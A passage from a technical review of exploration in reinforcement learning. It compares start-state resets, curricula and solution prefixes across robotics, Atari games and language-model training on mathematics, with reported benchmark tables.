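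The smallest change is to vary only the first token of a response. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, Kim and No (2026) studied opening tokens such as "First", "Let" and "To". For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, the most likely first token had an average probability of 65%, and the twentieth most likely had about 0.001%. Forcing the model to begin with the twentieth lowered its accuracy only from 87.7% to 85.4%, and the rest of the response was more varied than in ordinary samples.

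The REFT method picks four of the twenty most likely first tokens at random and gives each a quarter of the group. Technically, this is a reset to a state one token after the prompt, so it widens the starts by the smallest possible amount. If the only route to a solution starts with one of those twenty tokens, and the model normally picks that token once in 100,000 responses, REFT makes the route about 5,000 times as likely. But if the solution needs an idea halfway through that the model lacks, a different first token may not help at all.

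Kim and No also forced tokens at other positions. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K:

| Where training varied the token | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (GRPO) | 84.5% | 98.6% |
| First token | 86.3% | 99.4% |
| Second token | 85.3% | 98.5% |
| Highest-entropy position in the first 64 | 85.4% | 98.0% |

At pass@64, the model trained with varied first tokens solved about 10 more of the 1,319 questions than the GRPO model, 12 more than the second-token model and 19 more than the highest-entropy model, so the comparison depends on few questions. Four harder benchmarks left more room for improvement, and on these REFT raised pass@64 by an average of 3.1 points across three models and two training methods. REFT also produced fewer groups with no correct response than ordinary sampling did. When Kim and No kept GRPO's sampling but stopped training on the first token,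 the results barely changed, which suggests that the benefit comes from learning on the continuations of unusual openings.

### Problems that the model never solves

These experiments are strong evidence against the claim that the fixed prompt set is the bottleneck on problems a model sometimes solves. The model trained with the representation bonus matched or beat its base model at large $k$, using an unchanged list of problems. Changes to clipping and to the number of updates per batch also made large differences with the same prompts.

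The evidence is thinner for problems that the model never solves. Deng and colleagues tested a base model, a version fine-tuned on written solutions, and that fine-tuned version after reinforcement learning, giving each 640 attempts at each of 60 AIME problems. None of the three sets of unsolved problems contained another, so after each stage of training the model solved some problems it had previously missed and missed some it had previously solved. Fixed starts therefore don't rule out new successes, which can arise when progress on one problem carries over to another. But more problems went unsolved after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning alone, and chance could explain some of the gains and losses.

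*ExpRL* (Xiang, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) tested this case more directly by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct only on mathematics problems that it had failed in all of 64 attempts. At 95% confidence, the model's success rate on such a problem could still be as high as about 4.6%, so occasional successes were still possible during GRPO training. Even so, among the methods that trained on the model's own responses, GRPO reduced entropy fastest and made the fewest problems solvable.

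ExpRL changes the reward but keeps the same prompts. A judge, here a copy of the original model, compares each response with a written solution that the policy never sees and grades its progress from 1 to 5. One version grades the whole response, while the other grades it after each section and reinforces the sections that raised the grade. A response that finds the right reduction but makes an arithmetic mistake can therefore score higher than one that makes no progress, although an ordinary verifier would give both zero. The model then trains on the same problems using ordinary GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards. The table shows results on AIME 2026, which was not in the training data.

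| Preparation | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@1 after ordinary GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5% | 80.3% | not reported |
| GRPO | 51.4% | 77.6% | 58.8% |
| Self-distillation | 53.9% | 78.3% | 58.4% |
| ExpRL, whole response | 57.5% | 81.0% | 61.7% |
| ExpRL, section by section | 57.5% | 81.1% | 63.4% |

Self-distillation trains the model to imitate a copy of itself that can see the written solution. It also kept entropy high but ended no better than GRPO, so high entropy was not enough. ExpRL beats the untrained model at pass@16 by less than one point here and by about three points on HMMT, another competition. On new problems, then, it improved the model's reliability more than it widened the range of problems the model could solve. The section-by-section version was the fastest to start solving the training problems.

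Every response in these runs began from the original prompt, so a fixed start did not prevent the model from learning to solve problems it had previously failed. GRPO lacked a way to distinguish promising failures from hopeless ones. ExpRL's judge uses the problem's written solution to do this, and is less accurate without the right one. On mathematics, its error rate was 18% with the correct solution, 39% with no solution and 50% with a solution to a different problem. These figures average the rates at which the judge overrated wrong responses and underrated correct ones.

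The ranking reversed in programming, where the judge did equally well without a reference. On one benchmark, a model trained with GRPO on the results of running its code solved 55% of the problems on the first attempt, compared with 42% for ExpRL.

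## Resets in robotics and games: starting near the goal or returning to visited states

The methods so far explore from a fixed start. Researchers in robotics and games have often changed the start instead, since a simulator can put a robot arm or a game character into any state. Some start the agent next to the goal and move the start farther away as the policy improves. Others record the states the agent has found and return it to them to explore further.

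### Reverse curriculum generation

The backward schedule for the chain of 20 choices requires someone to list every state in advance. In *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) avoided most of this by supplying a single state in which the task is complete and having their program generate the other starts.

One of their tasks was to slide a ring down a peg with a simulated robot arm. If the policy is rewarded only for success, it almost never gets a reward, because the arm first has to line the ring up with the top of the peg. If it is rewarded for bringing the ring closer to the bottom of the peg, it gets rewards often, but it learns to put the ring down beside the peg and never learns to lift it over the top.

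Reverse curriculum generation keeps the simple reward and changes the starts. After the first step below, it repeats the other four:

1. Make a list of starts that contains only the goal state.
2. Take random walks of 50 actions from states on the list until there are 10,000 states, and keep 200 of them at random.
3. Add 100 starts that were useful in earlier rounds.
4. Train the policy from these 300 starts for five updates.
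5. Keep the starts from which the policy succeeded between 10% and 90% of the time.

The walks use random actions because random changes to the arm's joints often produce impossible states, such as an arm that passes through the peg. Any state the robot reaches by acting is physically possible. The limits in step 5 remove starts that the policy has mastered or can't yet solve, for the same reason that GRPO learns nothing from zero-signal groups. The older starts in step 3 keep the policy from forgetting what it has learned. To save computation, Florensa and colleagues estimated success rates from the training episodes. These estimates are rough because some starts may get only one or two episodes, but they worked well enough.

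The method assumes that the designer can reset the robot to any state and knows at least one goal state, and that random actions can lead from the goal to every start that matters and back. Florensa and colleagues considered these assumptions reasonable for many assembly tasks, especially in simulation.

The policies were meant to succeed from anywhere in a wide area around the goal, so the baseline trained on starts spread evenly over that area. It reached the goal about 10% of the time on the ring task and about 2% of the time on a second task, in which the arm had to insert a key and turn it. The baseline succeeded only from starts where little remained to be done. The ring was already on the peg in 14% of the ring task's test starts, and the key was somewhere inside the keyhole in 22% of the key task's test starts. Policies trained with the reverse curriculum, using the same training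 algorithm and reward as the baseline, learned to reach the goal from many distant starts on both tasks.

The baseline used a wide spread of starts, as Kakade and Langford had recommended. This didn't help much here because an untrained policy still had almost no chance of reaching the goal from most of them. In a simple maze, some baseline runs learned to approach the goal from only one side. The few early successes happened to come from that side, and the policy then moved in the same direction everywhere.

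Without the selection in step 5, the method still beat the baseline but learned more slowly. In the simple maze, Florensa and colleagues were also able to test starts from the whole maze before each round and train only on those of suitable difficulty. This worked even better but took orders of magnitude more samples, which rules it out for harder tasks.

### Learning from one demonstration

A recorded solution can replace the random walks. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) used such a recording to train an agent on an Atari game in which the player collects keys and treasure while avoiding traps. Pressing buttons at random earns the first reward about once in half a million steps.

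Salimans and Chen recorded about 15 minutes of play that scored 71,500 points, using a tool that let them rewind the game and correct mistakes. Training began near the end of the recording. Whenever at least 20% of the attempts matched or beat the recorded score for the remaining part, the starting point moved a little earlier. The agent earned reward for points, not for copying the recorded moves, so it could deviate from them. It finished with 74,500 points, partly by collecting more diamonds and partly by waiting for a key to reappear, which Salimans and Chen had not known was possible. The best earlier result they list is 41,098 points.

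They also tested the method on a toy problem much like the chain of 20 choices. The number of steps grew with the square of the chain's length when the start moved backward, and exponentially when every episode began at state 1. The quadratic growth agrees with the earlier count of two tries per state, because tries get longer as the start moves back. The 40 tries for 20 states add up to 420 choices, and the 80 tries for 40 states add up to 1,640.

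Salimans and Chen found that starting episodes from demonstration states helped only when they moved the start gradually backward through the demonstration. On difficult games, they also had to adjust the schedule to the agent's progress.

The resulting policy was fragile. Its average score fell to about 10,000 under *sticky actions*, a standard robustness test in which the game repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time. Training took 128 graphics processors two weeks, so Salimans and Chen could not repeat it to see how much results varied. The method also worked much worse on two other Atari games, Gravitar and Pitfall. An agent that starts earlier in a recording almost never reaches exactly the later states it has already practised from, so it has to recognise that slightly different states call for the same action. Salimans and Chen suspect this was harder in Gravitar and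 Pitfall because their images are harder to interpret.

### Go-Explore

A recording is available only if somebody has already solved the task. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) presents Go-Explore, which finds its own solutions by keeping a record of where the agent has been.

Go-Explore addresses two problems with ordinary exploration. Ecoffet and colleagues call the first *detachment*. Suppose a maze has two long corridors and the agent earns a bonus for visiting new squares. It explores half of the left corridor and then, by chance, spends a long time in the right one. By then the policy may have forgotten how to get back to the unexplored half of the left corridor, and the squares on the way there no longer earn a bonus.

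The other problem, *derailment*, occurs when the agent's random actions keep it from getting back to a distant place. If the route takes 100 exact steps and the agent has a 5% chance of making a random wrong move at each one, it arrives only 0.6% of the time. Reducing the randomness makes the route more reliable, but then the agent hardly explores once it gets there.

Go-Explore keeps an *archive* of visited states, separate from the policy. It groups similar states into *cells*. In the Atari experiments, it does this by shrinking each screen image until similar screens become identical. For each cell, the archive holds a saved simulator state and the sequence of actions that led there. If the agent later reaches the same cell with a higher score or by a shorter route, the new entry replaces the old one.

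The program then picks a cell, returns to it and explores from there. The probability of picking a cell is proportional to

$$W = \frac{1}{\sqrt{C_{\text{seen}} + 1}},$$

where $C_{\text{seen}}$ is the number of earlier exploration rounds that visited the cell. A cell that no round has counted yet has a weight of 1, and one with 99 visits has a weight of 0.1. Well-known cells therefore become less likely choices but never disappear from the archive. To return, the program loads the saved state, which takes no actions and so can't derail. The agent then takes 100 random actions, repeating its previous action 95% of the time so that it moves far enough to find something new. Any new cells go into the archive.

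This phase produces lists of actions rather than a trained policy, and the lists work only if the game responds the same way every time. In a second phase, *robustification*, Ecoffet and colleagues used these lists in place of a human recording to train a policy with a modified version of Salimans and Chen's backward method. They added sticky actions during training and testing. The table shows scores for four of the eleven hard games they tested this way.

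| Game | Average human | Previous best | Exploration phase | After robustification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 11,618 | 24,758 | 43,791 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 26,364 | 60,529 | 95,756 |
| Pitfall | 6,463 | 0 | 6,945 | 6,954 |
| Gravitar | 3,351 | 3,906 | 13,385 | 7,588 |

On Gravitar, the policy scored little more than half of what had been reached during exploration. On Montezuma's Revenge, it used no human recording and scored far above the 10,000 points that Salimans and Chen's agent averaged with sticky actions.

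The definition of a cell has a large effect on scores. When Ecoffet and colleagues defined cells by the character's room and position, and for Montezuma's Revenge also by the level and the keys collected, average scores rose to 1,731,645 on that game and 102,571 on Pitfall. Defining cells this way requires a person to know which features of the game matter.

Ecoffet and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf and was rewarded only for success. PPO earned no reward in a billion frames. Adding a bonus for visiting rare cells, with the same cells as Go-Explore, produced no successes in two billion. Go-Explore's exploration phase found solutions for all four shelves in 20 million frames, and 198 of 200 robustification runs then learned a reliable policy. The runs with the bonus discovered how to grasp the object, but 18 of the 20 examined visited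 the grasping state at most a tenth as often as the state of only touching the object. This suggests derailment, since the agent had an incentive to return to the grasp it had found but rarely managed to.

### Start sets that cover too little

A method that generates its own starts can become biased towards the region where it first succeeds. Chiu, Tuan and colleagues (2021), in *Parallelized Reverse Curriculum Generation*, found this when they used Florensa and colleagues' method to train a simulated arm to grasp a block. In their version, PPO's *critic*, the network that predicts reward, also determines which starts are suitable. If its predictions are wrong for one side of the block, the method may stop generating starts there, and the policy then gets no practice that would correct the error. Two models trained the same way from different initial weights succeeded from quite different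 positions.

Chiu and colleagues therefore trained several policies at once, each with its own critic, and swapped critics between randomly chosen pairs every 20 rounds. Each policy then practised from starts selected by a critic that had learned in other regions. With four policies, swapping usually improved results on grasping, opening a door and inserting a key when the arm began far from the object. It made little difference when the arm started close to the object in a fixed pose. With only two policies, swapping sometimes made the results worse.

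Chiu and colleagues did not compare their result with the best of four independent runs, so part of the gain may come from choosing the best of the four policies at the end. Four policies that shared one pool of starts without swapping critics explored less, which suggests that swapping helped too.

Demonstrations have a similar weakness. Five recordings of a robot inserting a peg into a hole show only five initial arrangements of the peg and the hole, and a policy that handles all five may fail on a sixth. Tao, Shukla and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Forward Curriculum Learning for Extreme Sample and Demo Efficiency*, deal with this in two stages. In the first, each demonstration has its own backward schedule, and its start moves earlier after three successes in a row from the current point. They compared this with other ways of choosing demonstration states, measuring how long the policy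 took to succeed almost every time from the beginnings of all five demonstrations:

| Choice of starts | Simulator steps needed |
|---|---|
| Random states from the demonstrations | over 1,000,000 |
| One backward schedule for all demonstrations | 415,000 |
| A separate backward schedule for each | 241,000 |

The second stage widens the starts to the full range of initial arrangements. The program draws 1,000 arrangements and adds those from the demonstrations. It gives the highest priority to arrangements that the policy sometimes solves, then to those it never solves, and the lowest to those it solves reliably. At first, the arrangements the policy sometimes solves tend to resemble the demonstrations, so it learns to solve those before arrangements that differ more.

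This was the only method tested that had some success on all 21 simulated manipulation tasks, with at most five demonstrations per task. The second stage helped most when demonstrations were scarce, clearly improving results with one demonstration for picking up a cube, five or fewer for stacking cubes, and ten or fewer for inserting a peg.

The choice of demonstrations still affects learning. Tao and colleagues trained five peg-insertion policies on one set of five demonstrations, and all five policies learned the task. With another set, three of the five runs had almost no success after two million steps. Such poor sets seem uncommon, since only one of 30 runs with randomly chosen demonstrations had not passed 80% success after six million steps.

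### Actions that cannot be undone

Florensa and colleagues' third assumption fails for tasks with irreversible steps. Suppose a robot has to crack an egg into a bowl. Random movements from the finished state will never put the egg back into its shell, so they can't produce the start states the policy needs. Text generation has the same problem, because a model that continues from a finished solution can only add to it.

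A demonstration solves this problem because it passes through the earlier states in the normal order, and the simulator can save each one. Go-Explore's archive likewise holds a copy of the state before the egg broke, so exploration can continue from there however often the robot drops the egg.

Random walks can also fail in worlds where most actions are reversible. In *Automated curriculum generation for Policy Gradients from Demonstrations*, Srinivasan, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues (2019) tried them in BabyAI, a set of grid worlds where an agent follows written instructions. On one level, a random walk starting one step from the goal ended at the goal 34% of the time. They instead took starts from 1,000 demonstrations and moved the start backward one step at a time.

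The backward schedule solved three levels that involve unlocking a door, none of which ordinary PPO could solve. The easiest took about 1.5 million frames. But the schedule was slower than PPO on very simple levels, and it failed on a large level called Pickup, where PPO reached 95% accuracy in about 76 million frames. The demonstrations on Pickup averaged 54 steps and ran up to 209, so the schedule had far more stages. Merging stages on a similar level did not help much.

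### Exploring without a restorable simulator

Loading a saved state is impossible on a physical robot, so Ecoffet and colleagues built a second version of Go-Explore in which a trained policy travels back to the chosen cell. The policy receives the next cell on the best known route as its target and earns a small reward for reaching it or one of the few cells after it. If the policy gets stuck, the program gradually makes its actions more random. Once it reaches the chosen cell, it explores by taking random actions or by choosing further cells as targets.

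This version averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 on Pitfall, using cells based on room and position. Loading saved states and then robustifying had scored about 18 times as high on Montezuma's Revenge and 5 times as high on Pitfall. Only part of that gap comes from having to travel back, because the methods differ in other ways and the policy-based scores were still rising when training ended. Exploring with the policy, however, discovered about four times as many new cells as exploring with random actions.

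Travelling back to a state also tests whether the route there is reliable. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a busy highway and could use a safe bridge some distance away. If the program can save and reload states, it may move the robot between the cars one lucky step at a time, saving after each one. The archive then replaces the longer route over the bridge with a shorter one that no policy could repeat in different traffic. A robot that has to make the whole journey each time will rarely get through the traffic, so it is more likely to learn to use the bridge.

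All of these results come from simulation. Even the policy-based version restarts the game for each episode, and a physical robot has no equivalent restart. Tao and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that it needs resets, and they suggest training in simulation before moving the policy to a real robot.

### Resets in recent robot learning

Robotics researchers in 2026 mostly follow that route, and much of their effort goes into generating useful starts that are physically possible. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, dispense with both demonstrations and backward schedules. Their method, OmniReset, asks the user for an object to move, a way to sample goal positions, and the area in which the robot works. It then prepares four kinds of starts:

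- The object lies on the table and the gripper is anywhere in the work area.
- The object lies on the table and the gripper is next to it.
- The gripper holds the object in the air.
- The object is at or near its goal, for instance with a peg partly inserted, and the gripper is touching it.

To find states near the goal, the program places the object in its final position and applies small random forces to dislodge it. This resembles the random walks of 2017, except that the forces act directly on the object and the robot doesn't have to take it apart. The program simulates each resulting state for a few steps and discards any that are physically impossible. Throughout training, episodes start from any of the remaining states, in no particular order.

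The starts don't determine how the robot solves the task. Some starts had the robot holding a drawer firmly before putting it into a cabinet, but the trained policy didn't use those grasps and learned to flip the drawer over and push it in. Yin and colleagues then trained camera-based policies to imitate the simulation policies. On a real robot, the camera-based policies worked without further training and did substantially better than policies trained by imitation learning alone.

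*Staggered resets*, a 2025 technique, also change when parallel simulations restart, but Yin and colleagues point out that the distribution of start states stays the same. The technique makes training more stable but doesn't help the robot reach new states.

*ConCent* (2026) generates varied starts from a single demonstration. If the robot isn't touching anything at the chosen moment, the program moves the robot and the objects independently. If the robot is holding a block, the program moves both together so the grip stays the same. If the block is also touching the box it has to fit into, the program moves all three together. It discards any arrangement the arm can't reach.

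Preserving contact is harder when the demonstration is physically wrong. *Gen2Dex* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses AI-generated videos of human hands as demonstrations for robot hands. In these videos, fingers may pass through an object or hold it in a way that would let it fall. Before training, the program searches for nearby hand positions that touch the object without entering it, and keeps those that remain stable in simulation. Training starts from corrected states near the end of the video, then from progressively earlier ones.

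The policy gets little useful feedback from the object's movement until the hand has a stable grip, so starting late in the video lets it practise first with contact already made. The program stores the corrected states in advance, so it doesn't repeat the computationally demanding search for good contacts during training.

The value of a backward order seems to depend on the rest of the training setup. In Tao and colleagues' tests, starting from random demonstration states did much worse than following a backward schedule, whereas OmniReset succeeds without any order. Yin and colleagues attribute OmniReset's success to the number of simulations they run in parallel. With a large enough batch, the policy keeps learning from the starts it can solve and does not forget them, even while it fails from many others. The two studies also use different tasks, rewards and training algorithms, so comparing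 them does not show how much computation is needed before the order of the starts stops mattering.

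## Starting a language model partway through a correct solution

A written solution gives a language model a series of states that lead to success, as a recorded demonstration does for a robot. Suppose a correct solution to a mathematics problem is 1,000 tokens long. The training program adds the first 600 tokens, the *prefix*, to the problem and lets the model write several continuations. If half of them are right, the group provides a strong training signal, even if the model almost never solves the problem from the beginning. In the chain of 20 choices, a prefix with 12 right choices raises a random policy's success rate from about one in a million to one in 256.

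Training then adjusts only the tokens that the model wrote itself. For a problem $x$, a prefix $z$ and a continuation $y$ with advantage $A$, the gradient is the average over continuations of

$$A \sum_t \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, z, y_{<t}).$$

The prefix appears only as context, so no term in the gradient makes it more likely. The policy gradient assumes that the policy sampled the tokens it is trained on, and the model might almost never write this prefix. Supervised fine-tuning would instead train the model to write the solution's tokens. Leaving the prefix out of the gradient keeps training stable, but the update then doesn't directly teach the model to write a prefix, and in use the model gets the problem without one.

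### Moving the start along a demonstration

Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024) adapted the reverse curriculum from robotics to text in *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*. They usually cut each demonstration at five or six points, at line breaks where possible. After fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on the demonstrations, they trained it with PPO, starting from the cut nearest the answer and then from earlier ones. Their final method, R3, drops this order and trains on all the starts at once.

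| Training of Llama 2 7B | Average accuracy on eight reasoning tasks |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 60.2% |
| Then PPO from the problem | 61.5% |
| Then PPO with starts moving backward | 62.8% |
| Then PPO with all starts mixed (R3) | 65.6% |

The strict backward order was barely better than ordinary training. On GSM8K, accuracy dropped sharply whenever training moved to an earlier cut, and Xi and colleagues suspect that the model had overfitted to the simple patterns of the easier stage. But Salimans and Chen's agent needed the gradual order on Atari games. One likely reason for the difference is that the fine-tuned Llama model could already solve many problems from the beginning (42% on GSM8K), so it didn't depend on late starts for its first successes. Xi and colleagues also tried removing one group of starts at a time. Performance fell most without the starts farthest from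 the answer and changed little without the nearest ones.

*Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* applies resets to summarising Reddit posts, a task with no verifier. The reward comes from a separate model trained on people's choices between pairs of summaries. The paper's method, DR-PO, starts episodes partway through a human-written summary. With GPT-4 as the judge, DR-PO's summaries beat human-written ones in 70.2% of comparisons. The figure was 62.3% for PPO and 52.6% for DPO, which learns directly from the preference data without generating new text.

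The advantage generally grew with the share of episodes that began at a reset. GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries 60.7% of the time when no episodes began at a reset, 66.5% when half did and 68.5% when all did, though each figure comes from a single run. Practice at finishing human-written summaries therefore made the model better at writing whole ones. But the summaries had at most 53 tokens, so even the latest reset was close to the beginning of the summary.

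With enough samples, DR-PO is also guaranteed to learn a policy about as good as any policy that the data *cover*. The data cover a policy if each of its responses is at least some fixed fraction as likely in the data as under the policy. Coverage matters for the reward model too, since a reward model trained only on poor summaries may not rate a good one highly. The proof assumes that the data come from the fine-tuned model that training starts with, but the experiment reset to summaries written by people.

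### Problems that fail 128 times in a row

The models in those two studies already succeeded fairly often, but in *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) studied mathematics problems that a model almost never solves. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct 128 attempts at each candidate problem, with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt, and kept the problems on which every attempt failed. At 95% confidence, the success rate on such a problem could still be as high as 2.3%. They later tested the untrained model on the set and measured a pass@1 of 0.57% and a pass@16 of 7.4%. These scores are consistent with the selection rule, because a model with a 0.57% chance of solving a problem will fail 128 times in a row nearly half the time. The set therefore includes both problems that the model solves very rarely and others that it may be unable to solve.

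They first tried three remedies that don't change the start states. An entropy bonus, combined with a penalty for drifting from the original model, made no more problems solvable than plain training did. Entropy rose steeply early in the run and never returned to its earlier level.

Loosening the upper clipping limit, which helped *DAPO*, also raised entropy, but the model didn't solve noticeably more problems. Qu and colleagues' explanation is that a correct response to a hard problem contains many tokens to which the model gives low probability. One update can't make the whole response likely, but it can take probability away from the model's usual tokens and give some of it to words such as "wait" and "maybe", which almost anything can follow. After many such updates, the model explores more or less at random. The results varied a lot with the clipping limit, so the experiment doesn't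 rule out that some other limit would help.

The third remedy was to optimise pass@k directly. In their version, each correct response in a group of $n$ gets a reward of $k/n$, and each incorrect one gets $k/n$ times the chance that $k-1$ of the other responses, picked at random, include a correct one. With eight responses and $k=4$, an incorrect response gets 43% as much reward as a correct one if the group contains one success, and 97% as much if it contains four. This shrinking difference stops the model from perfecting problems it already solves. But when all eight responses fail, every reward is still zero. The model learned to solve fewer hard problems as $k$ increased.

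### Interference from easy problems

A fourth idea is to train on easier problems as well, in the hope that the skills carry over to the hard ones. Qu and colleagues combined 256 hard problems with 256 that the model solved about 30% of the time. Performance on the hard problems improved faster at first than when training on hard problems alone, but levelled off lower. Using problems with a 60% success rate instead left even more of the hard ones unsolved.

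Qu and colleagues attribute this to *ray interference*, a term from earlier work on reinforcement learning. Problems that already earn reward supply most of the gradient, so updates to the shared parameters mainly improve the model on those problems. The model then earns still more reward on them, while hard problems supply almost no gradient to counteract the change. Nguyen and colleagues describe a related effect, negative interference.

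To isolate the effect, Qu and colleagues trained a model on just one easy and one hard problem. When the two were unrelated, the model quickly mastered the easy problem but took much longer to learn the hard one than when it trained on that problem alone. A related easy problem slowed learning less, if at all. The paper's text describes a slight speed-up over training on the hard problem alone, but a figure caption describes a slowdown.

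*Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, an earlier version of the work, tracked an ordinary training run on a mixed set of problems. The share of problems the model failed in all 16 attempts fell at first and then rose. After about step 150, the model was failing some problems it could solve before training. Meanwhile, the share it solved in all 16 attempts kept growing.

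Less practice on hard problems could explain part of the damage in the larger mixtures. If a program samples uniformly from 256 hard problems and 1,000 easy ones, only about one prompt in five is hard. But reduced practice doesn't fully explain the results once the mixture includes prefixes.

### Human-written prefixes

POPE (privileged on-policy exploration) takes its prefixes from existing solutions, such as human-written solutions to competition problems. Before training, it tries several evenly spaced prefixes for each hard problem on the model and keeps the shortest that leads to at least one correct answer. If none does, it picks a random prefix shorter than a quarter of the solution. Training then uses equal numbers of hard problems with and without prefixes.

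POPE puts the prefix in the prompt as quoted text, with an instruction to study the partial solution and continue from it. R3 instead resets the model into the middle of its own response. POPE relies on the model's ability to follow instructions, and the model can still revisit or question the quoted steps.

| Training problems | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
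|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| Hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| Hard, with prefixes | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% | 37.2% |
| Hard and 256 easy, with prefixes | 14.3% | 38.9% | 58.8% | 38.1% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 37.0% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy, with prefixes | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% | 40.5% |

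In all these tests, the model gets the problem without a prefix. Ordinary training on the hard problems alone raised pass@1 from 0.6% to 13.6%, so the original starts were less of an obstacle than 128 straight failures suggest. Training with prefixes added only another two points. It helped more at pass@16, adding almost ten points, or about 25 of the 256 problems.

Prefixes helped most where easy problems had done the most harm. With 1,000 easy problems in the mixture, adding prefixed versions of the hard problems raised pass@1 on the hard set from 2.2% to 14.0%. This made the unprefixed hard problems an even smaller share of the mixture, so dilution can't fully explain the harm the easy problems had done. The model earned reward on the prefixed versions from early on, and what it learned from them carried over to the unprefixed ones.

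Qu and colleagues highlight an AIME score of 58%, up from 48% before training. Nearly all of that gain came from the easy problems, since training on the same mixture without prefixes gave 57.2%. The HMMT results are better evidence that prefixes help. With 1,000 easy problems in both runs, prefixes raised pass@16 from 60.1% to 70.4%.

The same solutions were much less useful as text to imitate. Fine-tuning on the complete human solutions left pass@1 on the hard set at 2.0% and lowered the AIME score from 48.1% to 33.9%. Fine-tuning on the prefix followed by the model's own correct continuation reached 5.1% on the hard set, but reinforcement learning from that checkpoint solved hardly any more hard problems than reinforcement learning from the original model. Human solutions are short and skip steps that a reasoning model normally writes out, so copying them can disrupt how the model works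 through a problem.

POPE's prefixes stay the same throughout training, so its start distribution is as static as the one in ordinary RLVR. The improvement came from adding better starts and did not require changing them during training.

### Prefixes from the model's own rare successes

Human solutions aren't always available. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) take prefixes from the model's own correct responses, even if these are rare. A laboratory may already have such responses from earlier training runs. If not, it can sample the model repeatedly until an attempt succeeds, which is called *rejection sampling*.

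The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to write long chains of reasoning, then selected 1,000 mathematics problems that the resulting model failed in all of 512 attempts. Further sampling produced one correct response, or *trace*, for each problem. Their method, PrefixRL, cuts each trace at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length and adds the text before each cut to the problem as a prefix. The training set contains the 3,000 prefixed problems and the 1,000 originals, and the model writes eight responses each time it is given one of these problems.

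As the prefix grows, the model's success rate often rises suddenly. On five example problems, it stayed near zero until the prefix included a decisive idea, such as a particular lemma, and then jumped. Cutting the solution between 40% and 80% of the way through usually includes that idea in the prefix while still leaving the model nontrivial work.

Setlur and colleagues measure computation by counting about two operations per parameter for each token the model reads or writes, and six more for each token used in an update. They include the computation used for all the failed attempts made while looking for correct traces. By this measure, PrefixRL reached a given accuracy on the original training problems with half the computation of the strongest baseline, which fine-tuned the model on the same traces before ordinary reinforcement learning. With equal computation, PrefixRL's accuracy was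 more than 45 percentage points higher and over three times the baseline's. The lead was 30 points for Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

The reported gains on new problems use different baselines. On AIME 2025, PrefixRL's pass@1 was 12 points higher than the fine-tuned baseline's with the same amount of compute. Setlur and colleagues also report increases from 38.2% to 61.3% on AIME and from 29.2% to 49.4% on HMMT 2025, but they don't name the model that produced the lower scores. If the AIME comparisons come from the same runs, the fine-tuned baseline would have scored about 49%, so the 38.2% must belong to a different model. The 12-point difference is therefore the safer measure of what PrefixRL adds for a lab that already has the traces.

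PrefixRL also widened the range of problems the model could solve. On the training problems, its pass@32 kept rising while that of the other methods levelled off. On AIME, its lead grew from 18 points at pass@8 to 28 at pass@64. Ordinary reinforcement learning improved the model's performance on a small group of problems, probably those on which it happened to sample a correct solution early, and left most of the others unsolved.

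Ordinary reinforcement learning from the fixed prompts stalled because it produced too few correct responses to learn from. Low entropy doesn't explain the stall, since the responses were still varied. Token entropy fell to as little as 0.01 in the run that started with fine-tuning, but stayed much higher with both PrefixRL and ordinary training.

### What the theorems assume

Three-quarters of PrefixRL's training problems have a prefix, so the method optimises a different objective from the one that matters in use, which is success without a prefix. Setlur and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises the sum of prefixed and unprefixed success also maximises unprefixed success.

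The proof assumes that every stored trace is correct and that the policy class contains a single policy $\mu$ that generates all of the traces with probability 1. This policy is optimal with and without prefixes, so adding the prefixed problems doesn't change the original goal, just as adding start states doesn't in general.

For an 8-billion-parameter model and 1,000 traces, the second assumption is fairly plausible, since a model of that size can nearly memorise them. It becomes less plausible as the number of traces grows, or if the policy confuses states that need different actions. The theorem also applies only to a policy that reaches the maximum, and real training stops well short of it. For example, one policy might solve 60% of the original problems and 70% of the prefixed ones, while another solves 50% and 95%. With three prefixed versions of each problem, the second policy scores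 higher on the objective, although the first is better in use because it solves more of the original problems.

A second theorem bounds how far the trained policy can fall short of the best one. For $T$ updates with $N$ responses each, the gap is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_0)}{T}} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\log\frac{T|\mathcal{F}|}{\delta}}.$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the initial model, KL measures how far $\mu$ is from $\pi_0$, $\mathcal{F}$ is a set of candidate value functions that includes the correct ones, and $\delta$ is the maximum allowed probability that the bound fails. The second term has no penalty for a mismatch between training states and good states, because training visits exactly the states along the stored traces.

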